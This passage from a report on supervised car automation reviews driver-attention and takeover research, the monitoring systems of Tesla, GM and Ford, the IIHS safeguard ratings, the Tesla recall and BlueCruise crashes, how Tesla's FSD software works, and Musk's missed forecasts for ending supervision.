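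The better evidence on where drivers look comes from *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2021). The study used video from owners' own cars, recorded around 290 moments on motorways when the driver switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked at the road less before they took over than afterwards, and looked more often at things unrelated to driving. This comparison is hard to interpret because drivers chose when to switch Autopilot off. If they did so as traffic got heavier, they would have looked ahead more afterwards in any car.

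A larger study by Fridman, Brown, Kindelsberger and colleagues (2019), *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, suggests otherwise. The MIT group recorded owners over more than 110,000 miles of Autopilot driving and examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off. In the difficult situations the researchers identified, drivers generally noticed the problem and took over in good time. The researchers found no sign that too much trust in the system had made these owners less able to respond.

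This is the strongest evidence for the supervised car, and it carries weight because it comes from owners in ordinary use. It also fits the two quick corrections in Mountain View. But those owners took over about once every six miles. Although many of these takeovers were routine, such as leaving the motorway, they gave drivers frequent practice and reminders of what the car could not do. The finding may describe how people supervise a system that often needs intervention, but it cannot show that they would do as well if they had to intervene only once a year.

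Looking at the road may not be enough either. Volvo researchers tested this on a closed track (Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Seventy-six people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour behind another vehicle. That vehicle then moved aside to reveal an obstacle, either a dummy car or a large rubbish bag, and the test car did not react. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept most of them watching. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

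Some of those drivers had expected the car to deal with it and realized too late that it would not. A failure rate above one in four after half an hour is poor for a safety measure meant to catch what the car misses. Most of the 76 drivers did respond in time, however, so the result can also count as evidence that drivers cope. The result also shows a limit to what cameras that check a driver's gaze can achieve.

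### The time needed to take over

Researchers have measured takeovers mostly in simulators, by having a car drive itself, alerting the driver and timing the response. Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) pooled this work in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already met a takeover in the same experiment, and when the alert was audible or could be felt. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down.

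Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers on a simulated motorway to resume control without urgency, when they felt ready. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading.

The two results are consistent. Drivers grab the wheel quickly when an emergency forces them to, but take longer when they can choose the moment, perhaps because they first want to know what is going on. A driver who takes over quickly may therefore not do it well.

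At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second. It travels about 78 metres during an average takeover of 2.7 seconds, before the driver has changed anything, and would travel about 750 metres during the slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's study. The NTSB cites an NHTSA finding that most developing crashes leave a driver less than three seconds to notice, understand and react.

In the Mountain View crash, the car was 114 metres from the cushion and travelling at 62 mph when it was fully inside the gore. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, stops a car from that speed in about 55 metres. A driver who was watching and braked after 1.5 seconds would have travelled another 42 metres before braking and stopped about 17 metres short of the cushion. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to brake would have hit it at over 30 mph. Both estimates ignore the car's acceleration.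 Steering back into the lane would have taken less room than stopping, as the same driver had shown twice before.

These laboratory studies all measured takeover time from an alert. In the four Tesla crashes, the driver had either no warning or half a second of warning. Without an alert, a driver reading a message on a phone may not notice the problem until they finish reading. The published takeover times are therefore a best case for supervised driving. They are a fairer guide to Level 3, where the system is meant to alert the driver when they need to take over.

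### Rare faults and the case for better software

Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, a car makes an error that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year with the system always on will meet such an error about every ten months, or every 20 months if the system drives only half of those miles. Between errors, the driver makes hundreds of trips on which watching the road makes no difference, and then has perhaps three seconds to respond correctly.

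Better software can make the driver a worse supervisor. As the software improves, drivers wait longer between errors. They lose the practice and reminders that errors provide, and their well-founded impression that nothing will happen grows stronger. The remaining errors are also likely to be unusual, since engineers tend to fix the common ones first, and unusual errors are harder to anticipate. Google's managers reached the same conclusion in 2013, based on much thinner evidence from their own commuters.

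However, other people on the road can be safer even when the driver is less attentive, provided the car makes few enough dangerous errors. If it makes a tenth as many, the driver can miss several times the share of them and there will still be fewer crashes.

This reply is correct within limits, which a simple calculation can illustrate. The number of crashes from this source is the number of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the driver misses. An attentive driver who covers 12,000 miles a year with an early system that makes a dangerous error every 100 miles will face 120 errors a year. If the driver misses one in a thousand, a crash will follow about once every eight years. The last column of the table gives the share that the same driver could miss, as the software improves, without crashing more often. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any maker's car.

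| Miles between dangerous errors | Errors per year at 12,000 miles | Average wait | Share the driver can miss with no increase in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 3 days | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 month | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 10 months | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 8 years and 4 months | 100% |

The reply holds in the bottom row, where the software is so good that a sleeping driver does no worse than the attentive driver of the early system. The danger is in the middle of the table. If we use the 28% from Volvo's test track in the third row, the driver crashes nearly three times as often as at the start, even though the software is a hundred times better. In the fourth row, the same 28% gives less than a third of the starting crash rate.

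The result depends heavily on how well the driver supervised at first. If the early driver missed one dangerous error in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, every figure in the last column rises tenfold, and by the third row any improvement in the software outweighs any decline in the driver. The attentive owners in the MIT study therefore complicate both sides' arguments, because they show that people can supervise well and that much could be lost if their supervision declines.

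The sum also leaves out how people respond to improvement. Owners of a better system are tempted to use it for more miles and on harder roads, both of which increase the number of errors they encounter. The table also omits crashes that automation might prevent but the driver would have caused alone, like the Prius driver's in Mountain View. Counts of interventions cannot show whether automation prevents more crashes than it causes, since they also fall when drivers stop watching. Only crash records can show that, and they are hard to compare fairly.

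## 2017 to 2026: hands-free driving spreads and cars begin to watch the driver

After the 2016 crash at Williston, the NTSB asked the six carmakers then selling Level 2 systems to prevent each system from being used outside the conditions it was designed for, and to find a better way to check drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. Ford, which did not yet sell such a system, later followed both suggestions for hands-free driving. Even so, two Fords were in fatal crashes eight days apart in early 2024, both with the hands-free system on. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains what went wrong.

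### Hands-free driving on mapped roads

General Motors (GM) built two safeguards into Super Cruise, which it introduced in the Cadillac CT6 in 2017. According to Developments Today's *A milestone for assisted driving, not autonomous driving*, drivers could let go of the wheel only on restricted-access highways for which GM had detailed maps. The maps were made with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. An infrared camera also watched the driver. Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, would start on almost any road with lane markings but required the driver to hold the wheel.

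GM has since allowed hands-free driving on more roads. One expansion added about 350,000 miles in the United States and Canada, including some two-lane roads between towns, according to AP's *GM is nearly doubling the road miles*. GM said the system could handle some roads with intersections and crossing traffic, the hazard involved in the fatal Tesla crashes at Williston and Delray Beach. InsideEVs reported that the network now exceeds 750,000 miles. GM (2026) announced in April that customers had driven 1 billion hands-free miles, in nearly 750,000 cars across 23 models.

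Ford followed with BlueCruise in 2021. The Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes, has a forward camera, five radars, detailed maps, a driver-facing camera on the steering column, and a sensor that measures force on the wheel. Drivers can go hands-free at up to 80 mph in Blue Zones, Ford's name for mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. These zones cover more than 130,000 miles in North America, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Says Hands-Free Driving Is Up 88%*. Outside Blue Zones, the car can still steer itself on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph, if the driver keeps hold of the wheel.

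Nissan's ProPILOT Assist requires hands on the wheel, but ProPILOT Assist 2.0 does not. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo also sell Level 2 systems, and Chinese makers such as Xpeng and Li Auto offer supervised driving on city streets, including through junctions with traffic lights.

### The number of cars, and how much they use it

The makers' own figures add up to about 4 million cars that can drive at Level 2. A US recall in 2023 covered about 2 million Teslas with Autopilot, GM has 750,000 cars with Super Cruise, and Carscoops reports 1.22 million cars worldwide with BlueCruise. The total is a minimum, because any car that combines adaptive cruise control with continuous lane centring can drive at Level 2, and many makers sell the pair without a well-known brand name. Even a Ford whose owner has not subscribed to BlueCruise can drive at Level 2.

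The number of cars worldwide with Level 2 systems, which both steer and control speed, can only be estimated. Buyers take roughly 22 million new cars a year in China, 15 million in the United States and 13 million in Europe, or about 300 million over the six years from 2020 to 2025. If 15% of those cars had Level 2 systems, the total would be 45 million, and if 40% did, it would be 120 million. Both percentages are assumptions, chosen to give a wide range, and the calculation doesn't include older cars or other countries, or subtract cars since scrapped. It suggests a total in the tens of millions, and possibly above 100 million.

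Far fewer people are supervising these systems at any one time than own cars equipped with them. Ford owners drove 264 million miles with BlueCruise in 2025, while the number of equipped cars grew by 80%. If the fleet grew steadily, that works out at about 280 hands-free miles per car, or a little over 2% of a typical 12,000-mile year. GM had 500,000 Super Cruise cars on the road in mid-2025 and just over 200,000 monthly users. Those figures put the active share at about 40%, although InsideEVs gave it as roughly 60%.

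Low use limits the number of crashes that these systems can cause or prevent. It also means that many owners have little practice at supervising, since 280 miles is only four or five hours on a motorway.

### How a car checks on its driver

The oldest check, used in the first Autopilot, is a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel. A weight hung on the wheel can fool it, and it also warns some drivers who are holding the wheel. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a study in which 14 people drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. About half of their 3,858 attention warnings came while they had at least one hand on the wheel, because they were not moving it enough.

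A camera gives more direct evidence. It films the driver's face, usually in infrared light so that it works at night. Software then locates the head and eyes, estimates the direction of gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument display or the centre screen. In the Mach-E, the driver counts as attentive only when looking at the windscreen zone. When the driver looks anywhere else, a timer starts and the car responds in steps.

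| Time looking away | What the Mach-E does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Shows a warning on the instrument display and sounds a chime, but omits the chime if the driver is looking at that display |
| 8 seconds | Adds the chime if the first warning was silent |
| Longer | Sounds a continuous alert and adds one that the driver can feel |
| Still no response | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines |

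Some makers also lock the driver out of the system. The Model 3 in the IIHS study would eventually stop and prevent the driver from restarting Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Tesla applies a longer penalty to Full Self-Driving (FSD), its supervised system for nearly all roads. According to Electrek, a driver who ignores warnings can receive a "strike", and five strikes lead to a suspension.

A driver facing the windscreen may be daydreaming or drunk. Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect only distraction. The car's separate drowsiness check relies on detecting unsteady steering, so it cannot work while the car is steering itself. The timer is also easy to reset, since a 0.2-second glance at the road is enough.

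### The 2024 safeguard ratings

In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of how well Level 2 systems guard against misuse. It tested 14 systems, sometimes two on the same car, and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None earned the top rating, good.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) explains that a system should meet several criteria, including monitoring both the driver's gaze and hands. If the driver stops paying attention, the system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it should add a third kind or begin slowing the car, and by 35 seconds it should begin slowing the car if it hasn't already. After that it should call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive.

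To keep drivers involved, IIHS also wanted them to start or confirm every lane change and to be able to adjust the steering without switching the system off. The car should not set off again by itself after a stop of more than two minutes, or if the driver is not looking at the road. The system should run only when the driver is wearing a seat belt and when automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention are on.

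The table gives the overall rating for ten of the systems and their scores in four of the categories, from the IIHS results.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable |
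| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla FSD (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |
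| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Poor |

Lexus Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began to slow after 16 seconds. Super Cruise was the only system to meet every emergency requirement, but it scored poorly on monitoring and would change lanes without the driver's confirmation. The Mercedes-Benz had no camera to monitor the driver. BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face.

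A system can have a low overall rating but score well in one category. Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring of the 14, although they failed to detect when a driver's hands were holding a phone-sized block of foam. Their weakest category was safety features. The ratings are based on set tests and don't measure how often a system's users crash.

IIHS expected rapid improvement because at least one system did well in each category and some faults needed only a software update. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall. In January 2026, the IIHS ratings table still listed only the same 14 systems, so it does not show whether the makers have improved their systems.

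### What drivers learn from reminders

The 14 people in the Model 3 study had never used Autopilot or a similar system. Over the month they drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received a warning about every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

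Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Video from around the warnings showed drivers looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how long they could wait and what would stop the alert, so the fall in escalations did not mean they had become more attentive.

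IIHS also reported on a larger Volvo trial, in which 29 volunteers each drove an S90 for four weeks. Some drove before Volvo updated the car's attention reminders and some afterwards. All the groups ate, groomed themselves and handled electronics more with Pilot Assist on than without it. Drivers with the updated reminders were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system but, unlike the earlier groups, did not become more distracted over the month. IIHS could not tell whether the update was responsible, partly because it had begun recruiting people who did more motorway driving.

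Both groups were small, and neither study compared the same system with and without reminders, so reminders may still prevent the longest lapses, which are probably the most dangerous. The results do show that drivers respond to whatever the car measures, so they will learn to push on the wheel if it measures force there.

### The recall of two million Teslas

NHTSA closed its first Autopilot inquiry in 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another in 2021, later numbered EA22-002, and this time also studied how well the car kept its driver engaged. The agency analysed 956 crashes that had occurred by the end of August 2023. Teslarati reported that it set aside 489 of them for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle being at fault. NHTSA found that foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

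On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered an estimated 2,031,220 cars across every model it had made with any version of Autopilot. Tesla's filing described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". This was a large change from the finding after Williston, because a design that made inattention too easy now counted as a safety defect in itself.

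Tesla sent out the remedy as a software update meant to strengthen the checks on drivers and make it clearer which mode the car was in. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and several reasons to doubt the remedy. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's early tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates, outside the recall, that seemed to address the same problems.

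By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an exceptionally high completion rate for a recall, but it only measures how many cars received the software. NHTSA opened RQ24-009 to examine whether their drivers now watch the road, and does not appear to have announced a result.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda had stopped in the Ford's lane. A car ahead of the Ford swerved round the Honda, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died in the collision.

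The driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, while the car covered about 167 metres, the camera system recorded him looking back and forth between the centre screen, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and the road, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds at a time. His three glances at the road totalled one second and were too short for him to recognise the danger, but each one reset the timer, so the system classed him as attentive.

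The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, expects a top-rated car to warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and to reset its count only after the driver has looked ahead for two seconds. By that standard, the Ford should have warned him about his repeated glances. That warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford had already warned its own driver twice for longer lapses, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he went back to looking at the screen both times.

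In Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The NTSB found that alcohol, possibly together with cannabis, had impaired the Mach-E's driver, and that she was probably using a phone. Newsday reported that she faced a charge of drink-driving homicide and that no trial date had been set.

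An image from two seconds before that crash shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and told him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so a driver could have read messages there indefinitely without a warning.

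Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow down for a vehicle that had been stationary since the sensors first detected it. At long range, a sign or a bridge can look like a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Ford also did not expect its automatic emergency braking to identify a stopped vehicle with enough certainty to brake at such speeds in the dark. The company therefore let people drive hands-free at up to 80 mph while relying almost entirely on them to notice a stopped vehicle.

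The NTSB recommended that Ford detect repeated short glances and phones held in the line of sight, require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is running, and set tighter limits on speeding. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in every new car with Level 2 capability. NHTSA has been researching driver monitoring but has no such standard. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

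Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations (KSAT, 2026), and NHTSA opened its own investigation into BlueCruise (WardsAuto). The NTSB credited Ford for monitoring drivers' gaze and restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads. Two crashes cannot show how often BlueCruise drivers fail, especially since makers may not hear about every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff read.

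### Tesla relaxes its warnings

While the NTSB was asking for stricter monitoring, Tesla was relaxing some of its own. In January 2023, before the recall, it had planned to let some FSD users switch off the reminder to hold the wheel. OECD's *Tesla to Allow Disabling of FSD Steering Wheel Safety Feature* (2023) classed the plan as a potential hazard.

By 2025 Tesla was using the cabin camera to track drivers' eyes. Version 13.2.9 of FSD made that system less sensitive to brief glances away from the road, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. Tesla had left the change out of its release notes, but its vice-president for Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed it and called it "much needed".

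In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would let people text and drive within "a month or two", once it had looked at the safety statistics. On 4 December someone asked him on X whether the newest version of Tesla's driving software, 14.2.1, allowed it. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," he replied. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Tesla's manual forbids drivers from using handheld devices with its driver-assistance features, and that safety experts called Musk's suggestion illegal.

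The software moved towards Musk's version. In version 14.3.3, from May 2026, how strictly the car monitors the driver depends on how assertively the owner has set it to drive. Tesletter's *Issue 412* described tests in which the fastest profile, "Mad Max", warned the driver promptly, while "Standard" allowed long periods of phone use. Teslarati posted a video of a driver using a phone for 80 seconds without an alert, long enough to travel about 1.4 miles at 65 mph. Because these were informal tests by enthusiasts, they show that drivers can use a phone without being warned, but not how often this happens.

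In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA objected to another feature, which suggests switching on FSD when the driver may be drowsy. The agency said this could encourage people to use FSD when they were unfit to supervise it, and asked how Tesla reconciled the feature with its position that drivers must stay attentive at all times.

There is a reasonable case for fewer warnings. Drivers who are warned while watching the road learn to ignore warnings or give up on the system. Someone who wants to read a message may switch the system off to avoid a strike, read the message while nobody is steering, and then switch the system back on. A more tolerant system would be safer for those few seconds. The Model 3 study partly supports this argument, since half of the warnings in it went to drivers with a hand on the wheel.

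If supervised cars crash less often than ordinary ones, warnings that annoy drivers into switching the system off could lead to more deaths. IIHS says there is little evidence that the systems reduce crashes, and Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, has called them "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". On that view, a driver who switches the system off and then watches the road loses only some comfort.

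Makers can also reduce false warnings without allowing more distraction. Tesla's 2026 software tracks the eyes more accurately and works better with glasses and in poor light, so drivers who are watching the road should get fewer false warnings. Letting drivers use a phone for 80 seconds doesn't help those attentive drivers, and it leaves a Level 2 system without the supervision it needs.

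## 2016 to 2026: Tesla's Full Self-Driving and the missed dates for ending supervision

Musk has treated supervision as a temporary duty since Tesla released Autopilot in 2015. By the end of 2026 Tesla had extended its software from motorway lanes to nearly all roads and rebuilt it around a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Owners still had to watch the road, though Musk continued to predict that they could soon stop.

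### From motorway lanes to nearly all roads

Mobileye, which supplied the image-processing chip for the first Autopilot, ended the partnership in July 2016 and later complained that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla replaced the equipment with new cameras and a new computer, known as Hardware 2. In October 2016 it announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving that would be much safer than a human driver. Buyers could pay $5,000 for an improved Autopilot and another $3,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD), which did not yet exist. The new cars could do less than the old ones until they caught up in March 2017.

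Navigate on Autopilot, released in October 2018, could take a car from a motorway's entrance ramp, through interchanges, to its exit. The driver had to confirm each lane change with the indicator until an update in April 2019 made this optional. Consumer Reports tried the lane changes without confirmation and called the system "far less competent" than a human driver.

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of owners the FSD Beta, which also drove on city streets under their supervision. It later extended the beta to owners who had paid for FSD and whose driving earned a high safety score from Tesla's own software. By September 2022 there were 160,000 testers in the United States and Canada. That November Tesla dropped the score requirement and opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought FSD.

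Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in 2024. The driver's duty to supervise the car did not change, and Tesla had already told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2021 that FSD was not capable of autonomous driving.

Version 15 reached the first owners on 21 November 2026, and Musk promised a wide release in December. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had said in October that customers would get the same software that Tesla's taxis use. Some of those taxis run unsupervised, but UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that they stay inside zones covering only parts of cities and mostly use low-speed routes away from motorways. Owners can switch on FSD almost anywhere, at motorway speed, so software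 good enough to run unsupervised in a taxi zone may still need a supervisor in a private car.

A single delivery in June 2025 illustrated this difference. A new Model Y drove about 15 miles from Tesla's factory in Texas to its buyer's home, with nobody aboard and, according to Musk, no help from remote staff. Tesla switched the car back to the supervised software when it arrived.

### From written rules to one network

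Until version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, FSD was a chain of separate programs.

1. Perception turned the camera images into a description of the surroundings, such as the edges of the lane, the position and speed of each vehicle, and the colour of a traffic light.
2. Planning used that description to choose a path and a speed. Engineers wrote much of this as rules, for example to stop at the line when the light is red.
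3. Control turned the chosen path into movements of the steering, accelerator and brakes.

Driving rules are hard to write because they have so many exceptions. A car should normally stay on its own side of the road, but it has to cross the centre line to pass a bin lorry that is blocking half of a narrow street. The engineers must specify how long the car waits first, how far over it may go, and what it does if a cyclist comes the other way. Each of these instructions may conflict with a rule they wrote for another street.

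Version 12 replaced the chain with a single network that takes in camera images and puts out steering, accelerator and brake commands, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan FSD-ohjelmisto kasvaa ennätysvauhtia* (2026), an article from a Finnish investment site. Engineers call this design "end-to-end". In the simplest form of training, the network produces a command from the images of a recorded drive, and the training program measures how far that command differs from what the human driver did. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over an enormous number of clips. With enough examples of people getting round bin lorries, the network learns to do it too, without anyone writing a rule for it.

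A network trained to copy good drivers sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because good drivers rarely let a car drift towards the kerb. After a small steering error, the network may be in a position it has hardly ever seen in training, where it is more likely to make a larger error. Developers therefore add other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and a scoring program rewards good results. Tesla updated this stage in its July 2026 release. Tesla also generates artificial scenes. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model* reports Musk's explanation that a large model produces realistic driving video for training, while a much smaller version in the car predicts what will happen next from recent camera images.

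Mistakes are also harder to trace and correct in an end-to-end network than in a chain of programs. In a chain, engineers can inspect what each program passed to the next, which is how investigators could establish that Uber's test car had misclassified Elaine Herzberg before it hit her. If the description of the surroundings was right and the car still did the wrong thing, the fault lay in a later program. An end-to-end network need not produce any such description, so it is harder to find out why it steered as it did. It also has no written rule to correct, so engineers add examples and retrain it. The new version may then behave differently on roads where the old one was reliable.

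Software updates are a particular problem for a supervisor. Owners learn where their car makes mistakes, as the driver in Mountain View had learned that his Autopilot steered towards the barrier, and an update can make some of that knowledge obsolete overnight. Teslarati generally admires the product, but its *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 gets release date from Elon Musk* (2026) lists faults that come and go between updates among the weaknesses of version 14, along with parking, speed control and navigation.

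Earlier versions drew the vehicles and lane lines that the system had detected on the driver's screen. In version 15, the driving model instead generates a lifelike scene viewed from above the car, called "Reality View". Teslarati cautions that this scene does not perfectly match every detection. Drivers should therefore look through the windscreen rather than rely on the screen to check whether the car has detected a stopped lorry.

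### What the fleet's data adds

42HOW's *Tesla's AI Advancements* (2025), citing Tesla's earnings call, reported that customers had driven more than 6 billion miles with FSD by October 2025. So many miles are valuable because they include rare events. Something that happens once in a million miles, such as a ladder falling from a van, would have occurred about 6,000 times in those miles, compared with about five times for a company whose test cars had covered 5 million miles. Tesla needs to keep only the clips that contain something useful.

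Drivers help find those clips. Salkunrakentaja reports that Tesla's training material gives extra weight to situations in which the driver had to intervene. An owner who brakes because the car has not slowed for a pedestrian marks the moment of the error and demonstrates a better response. Paying customers who supervise the software therefore help Tesla improve it, as well as guarding against its faults.

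But driver takeovers are an unreliable way to mark the software's errors. Many drivers take over because they want a different parking space or are tired of waiting behind a bus. If a driver doesn't notice an error and it does no harm, nothing marks it. If owners watch the road less as the software improves, Tesla loses some of this information when the remaining errors are hardest to find.

### Cameras alone, or lidar and maps

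Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras and ordinary navigation maps. Musk has called lidar, a laser sensor, "stupid, expensive and unnecessary". Waymo uses lidar, cameras and maps accurate to a few centimetres.

A camera records light and colour, and software must work out distance from the image. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of a laser pulse, and it works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, and they can read signs and traffic lights, which lidar cannot. They perform worse in fog, heavy rain and low sun.

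When glare hides the road from a forward camera, a car with lidar can still measure what is ahead. In a Tesla, the backup is the driver, but the same glare may dazzle the driver too, and fog affects both the driver and the camera. A driver is therefore less useful as a second sensor in bad visibility, because their weaknesses are largely the same as the camera's.

A detailed map records where the lane should be, so a car can follow the lane even if the paint has worn away, as it had at Mountain View. But the map is wrong once a road crew moves the lane, and a company has to survey each city before opening there, which takes Waymo several quarters, according to Salkunrakentaja. Tesla could offer FSD on streets it had never surveyed because an owner was there to handle whatever the system could not.

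Salkunrakentaja considers Waymo's results clearly more reliable so far. That does not settle the argument over lidar, because the two companies also differ in where they drive, how they test and how many staff they employ. Each company's sensors suit how it handles supervision. Tesla needed equipment cheap enough for millions of private cars and could rely on the driver to cover the system's gaps, which Waymo could not do in taxis without drivers.

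### Musk's forecasts

The table lists some forecasts for the end of supervision or for a step toward it. All are Musk's except the April 2026 forecast, which came from Tesla's earnings call.

| When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | Autopilot still needed supervision in 2018 |
| October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without a single touch of the controls | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
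| May 2017 | Drivers able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | Drivers still had to watch in 2019 |
| February 2019 | Trips from one car park to another without intervention by the end of the year | City-street software reached a few testers in October 2020 |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first taxi service opened in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
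| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 complete by the end of the year | The FSD Beta was a Level 2 system |
| January 2021 | Cars more reliable than a human driver by the end of the year | Owners still had to supervise |
| August 2022 | Self-driving in wide release in the United States by the end of the year | Tesla opened the beta to all North American buyers in November, with supervision |
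| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 later that year | Tesla added "Supervised" to the name in 2024 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California in 2025 | Taxis in Austin carried a monitor; owners still had to supervise |
| April 2025 | People able to sleep in their cars in many US cities by the end of the year | Owners still had to supervise |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised FSD for some customers perhaps late in 2026 | In October Tesla moved the target to the second quarter of 2027 |
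| 3 December 2026 | "Very close" to letting people sleep until they arrive; working worldwide in 2027 | Not yet known |

Only the August 2022 forecast came true on time, and only because it concerned how many people could use the software while still supervising it. In 2015 Musk said autonomy was three years away. Most of his later forecasts gave it a year or less, so an owner who believed them would have repeatedly expected supervision to end within a year. In July 2023 Musk acknowledged that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. Investors who sued over the forecasts lost in September 2024, when a judge accepted Tesla's argument that the forecasts were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism that no reasonable investor relies on.

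Musk's missed dates give little reason to trust his next one, but they don't mean the technology has stalled. FSD in 2026 does far more than Autopilot did in 2015. Any judgement about how close Tesla is to ending supervision has to be based on how often the software makes dangerous errors.

The latest target is also narrower than the earlier ones. Tesla plans to begin by letting owners add their cars to its taxi fleet, in the areas where that fleet already runs (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). An owner who commutes from outside such a zone would still have to supervise the car. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, Musk repeated the wider promise, and *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) notes that he had made the same commitment about sleeping a year earlier.

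### The cars that will always need a supervisor

In April 2026 Musk admitted that cars with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, would never run FSD without supervision. Tesla had already replaced the older computers of customers who bought FSD, so this was the second generation of hardware to fall short of the 2016 announcement. According to Salkunrakentaja, four million cars are affected.

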